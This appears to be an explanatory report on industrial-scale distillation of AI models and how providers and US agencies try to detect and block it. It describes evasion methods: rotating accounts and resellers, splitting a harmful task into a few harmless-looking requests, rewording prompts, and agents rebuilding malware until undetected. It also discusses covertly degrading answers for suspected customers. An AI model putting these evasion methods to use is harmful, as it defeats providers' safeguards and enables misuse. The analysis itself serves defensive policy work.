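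Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations without losing the recent reasoning, so careful developers can avoid most of the extra cost by rewriting their software. A large company can assign an engineer to do this, but a student with an old hobby project may find that it has stopped working. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's apps don't need to change anything.

On 20 November, OpenAI also changed its terms to require advance approval for any business that lets third parties connect directly to OpenAI's models. Businesses that only build a model into their own apps do not need approval. The rule lets OpenAI close an unapproved proxy without proving that anyone used it for distillation. However, honest resellers have to wait for approval, and customers who had no part in distillation also lose access when OpenAI closes their proxy.

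Providers also lose money when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing their paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. The company acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. Giving up revenue makes its claims of success somewhat more believable, but Anthropic also has an interest in showing governments and investors that it can protect its models.

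### What the American agencies recommend

In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

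The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates, though it doesn't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own observations.

The agencies first recommend better detection, including three signals that a velocity rule could count: an account using far more than its subscription would normally suggest, a new account immediately using its full allowance, and throughput on the scale of a large business. The first should help against teams of developers who share premium subscriptions, a practice the agencies describe. All three would be useful against a small number of busy accounts, such as Moonshot's hundreds, but they would probably have missed OpenAI's July campaign, in which the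 average user made four suspicious requests in two days.

The second recommendation is that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. Unlike after a refusal, the attacker doesn't immediately know to try something else. But the agencies also say that distillers check answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so this advantage may not last. And if the company wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets a worse answer without knowing it. A programmer can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or using another model, but may put a subtly altered answer straight into a product.

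Anthropic apologized in June for using invisible safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and said they had been the wrong tradeoff (apology reproduced in Willison, 2026). It had chosen them because it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model quickly, whereas visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them. It replaced the invisible safeguards with a visible switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. The agencies' advice, published three months later, would move companies back towards invisible safeguards.

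### Sharing between companies

The agencies' third recommendation is to compare activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and the resellers that connect customers to many models. Distillers spread their work across all of these, and some resellers automatically obscure who sent a request. When one route fails, the distillers' software switches to another. A company that bans 1,000 accounts may therefore record a large drop in distillation on its own service while the same requests continue elsewhere.

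AI companies already share some information. In February, Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that partners who had seen the same actors helped it identify some of the campaigns. OpenAI shared information about the July incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, after finding that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. It also advises developers to agree with their partners on standards for closing accounts, keep a record of successful attacks and repeat those attacks after every update to their defences.

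Sharing indicators of misuse involves much less data than pooling payment records, which central banks tested in Project Aurora. An indicator might be an internet address, a payment detail or the structure of a prompt, and another company can search for it in its own logs without seeing anyone else's conversations. If a distiller uses the same prompts at four companies, one discovery can expose accounts at all of them. But sharing indicators can't find a campaign that no company has noticed, whereas Aurora's combined records could.

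The companies are also unsure how much American competition law lets them share with each other, according to *ai rivals unite against chinese model theft*, an article by the news aggregator The Slop News that relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The worry would be understandable, since an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like an agreement to restrict competition. Banks have a law that protects them when they share suspicions.

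### Does any of this help against misuse that needs few requests?

In OpenAI's July campaign, thousands of accounts made the same kind of request, and each request was suspicious in itself. Once OpenAI knew the trick, even a stateless filter could look for a single attempt. The campaign therefore doesn't show that a provider can catch an attacker who splits a task into only four requests. Those requests don't resemble one another, so a count that reached 16,000 in July might never get past one. Honest programmers may also send every one of them.

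The penalties don't work well against decomposed tasks either. A service tightens an account's limits or charges it for blocked requests only after a safeguard has blocked something, and the service is willing to answer the pieces of a decomposed task. Even if it blocked all four pieces and charged one cent for each, the attacker would lose four cents.

A company also can't protect a model's answers by encrypting them and tying them to one account, as it can with the model's reasoning. Customers don't need to read the reasoning, but they do need to read a function they have asked for, so an attacker can copy it.

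The companies' disclosures contain little direct evidence about small-scale misuse. Anthropic's latest threat report covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, but the company chose the most notable and novel cases. In one, a Russian espionage group's AI agents repeatedly rebuilt its malware until security products no longer detected it. A ban can interrupt an operation like this, or the GTG-1002 campaign, because the attackers need continued access to the model. Someone who needed only four harmless-looking answers, and got them within a minute, would have no further use for the account and probably wouldn't appear in such a report.

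Distillation defences might help in one case, if a recipe for splitting a particular harmful task became popular. Thousands of people copying the same four prompts would leave a repeated pattern, as the distillers did, and companies could share that pattern with each other. But the companies would first need to obtain the recipe or notice the repetition, and a user who reworded the prompts would again look like any other programmer.
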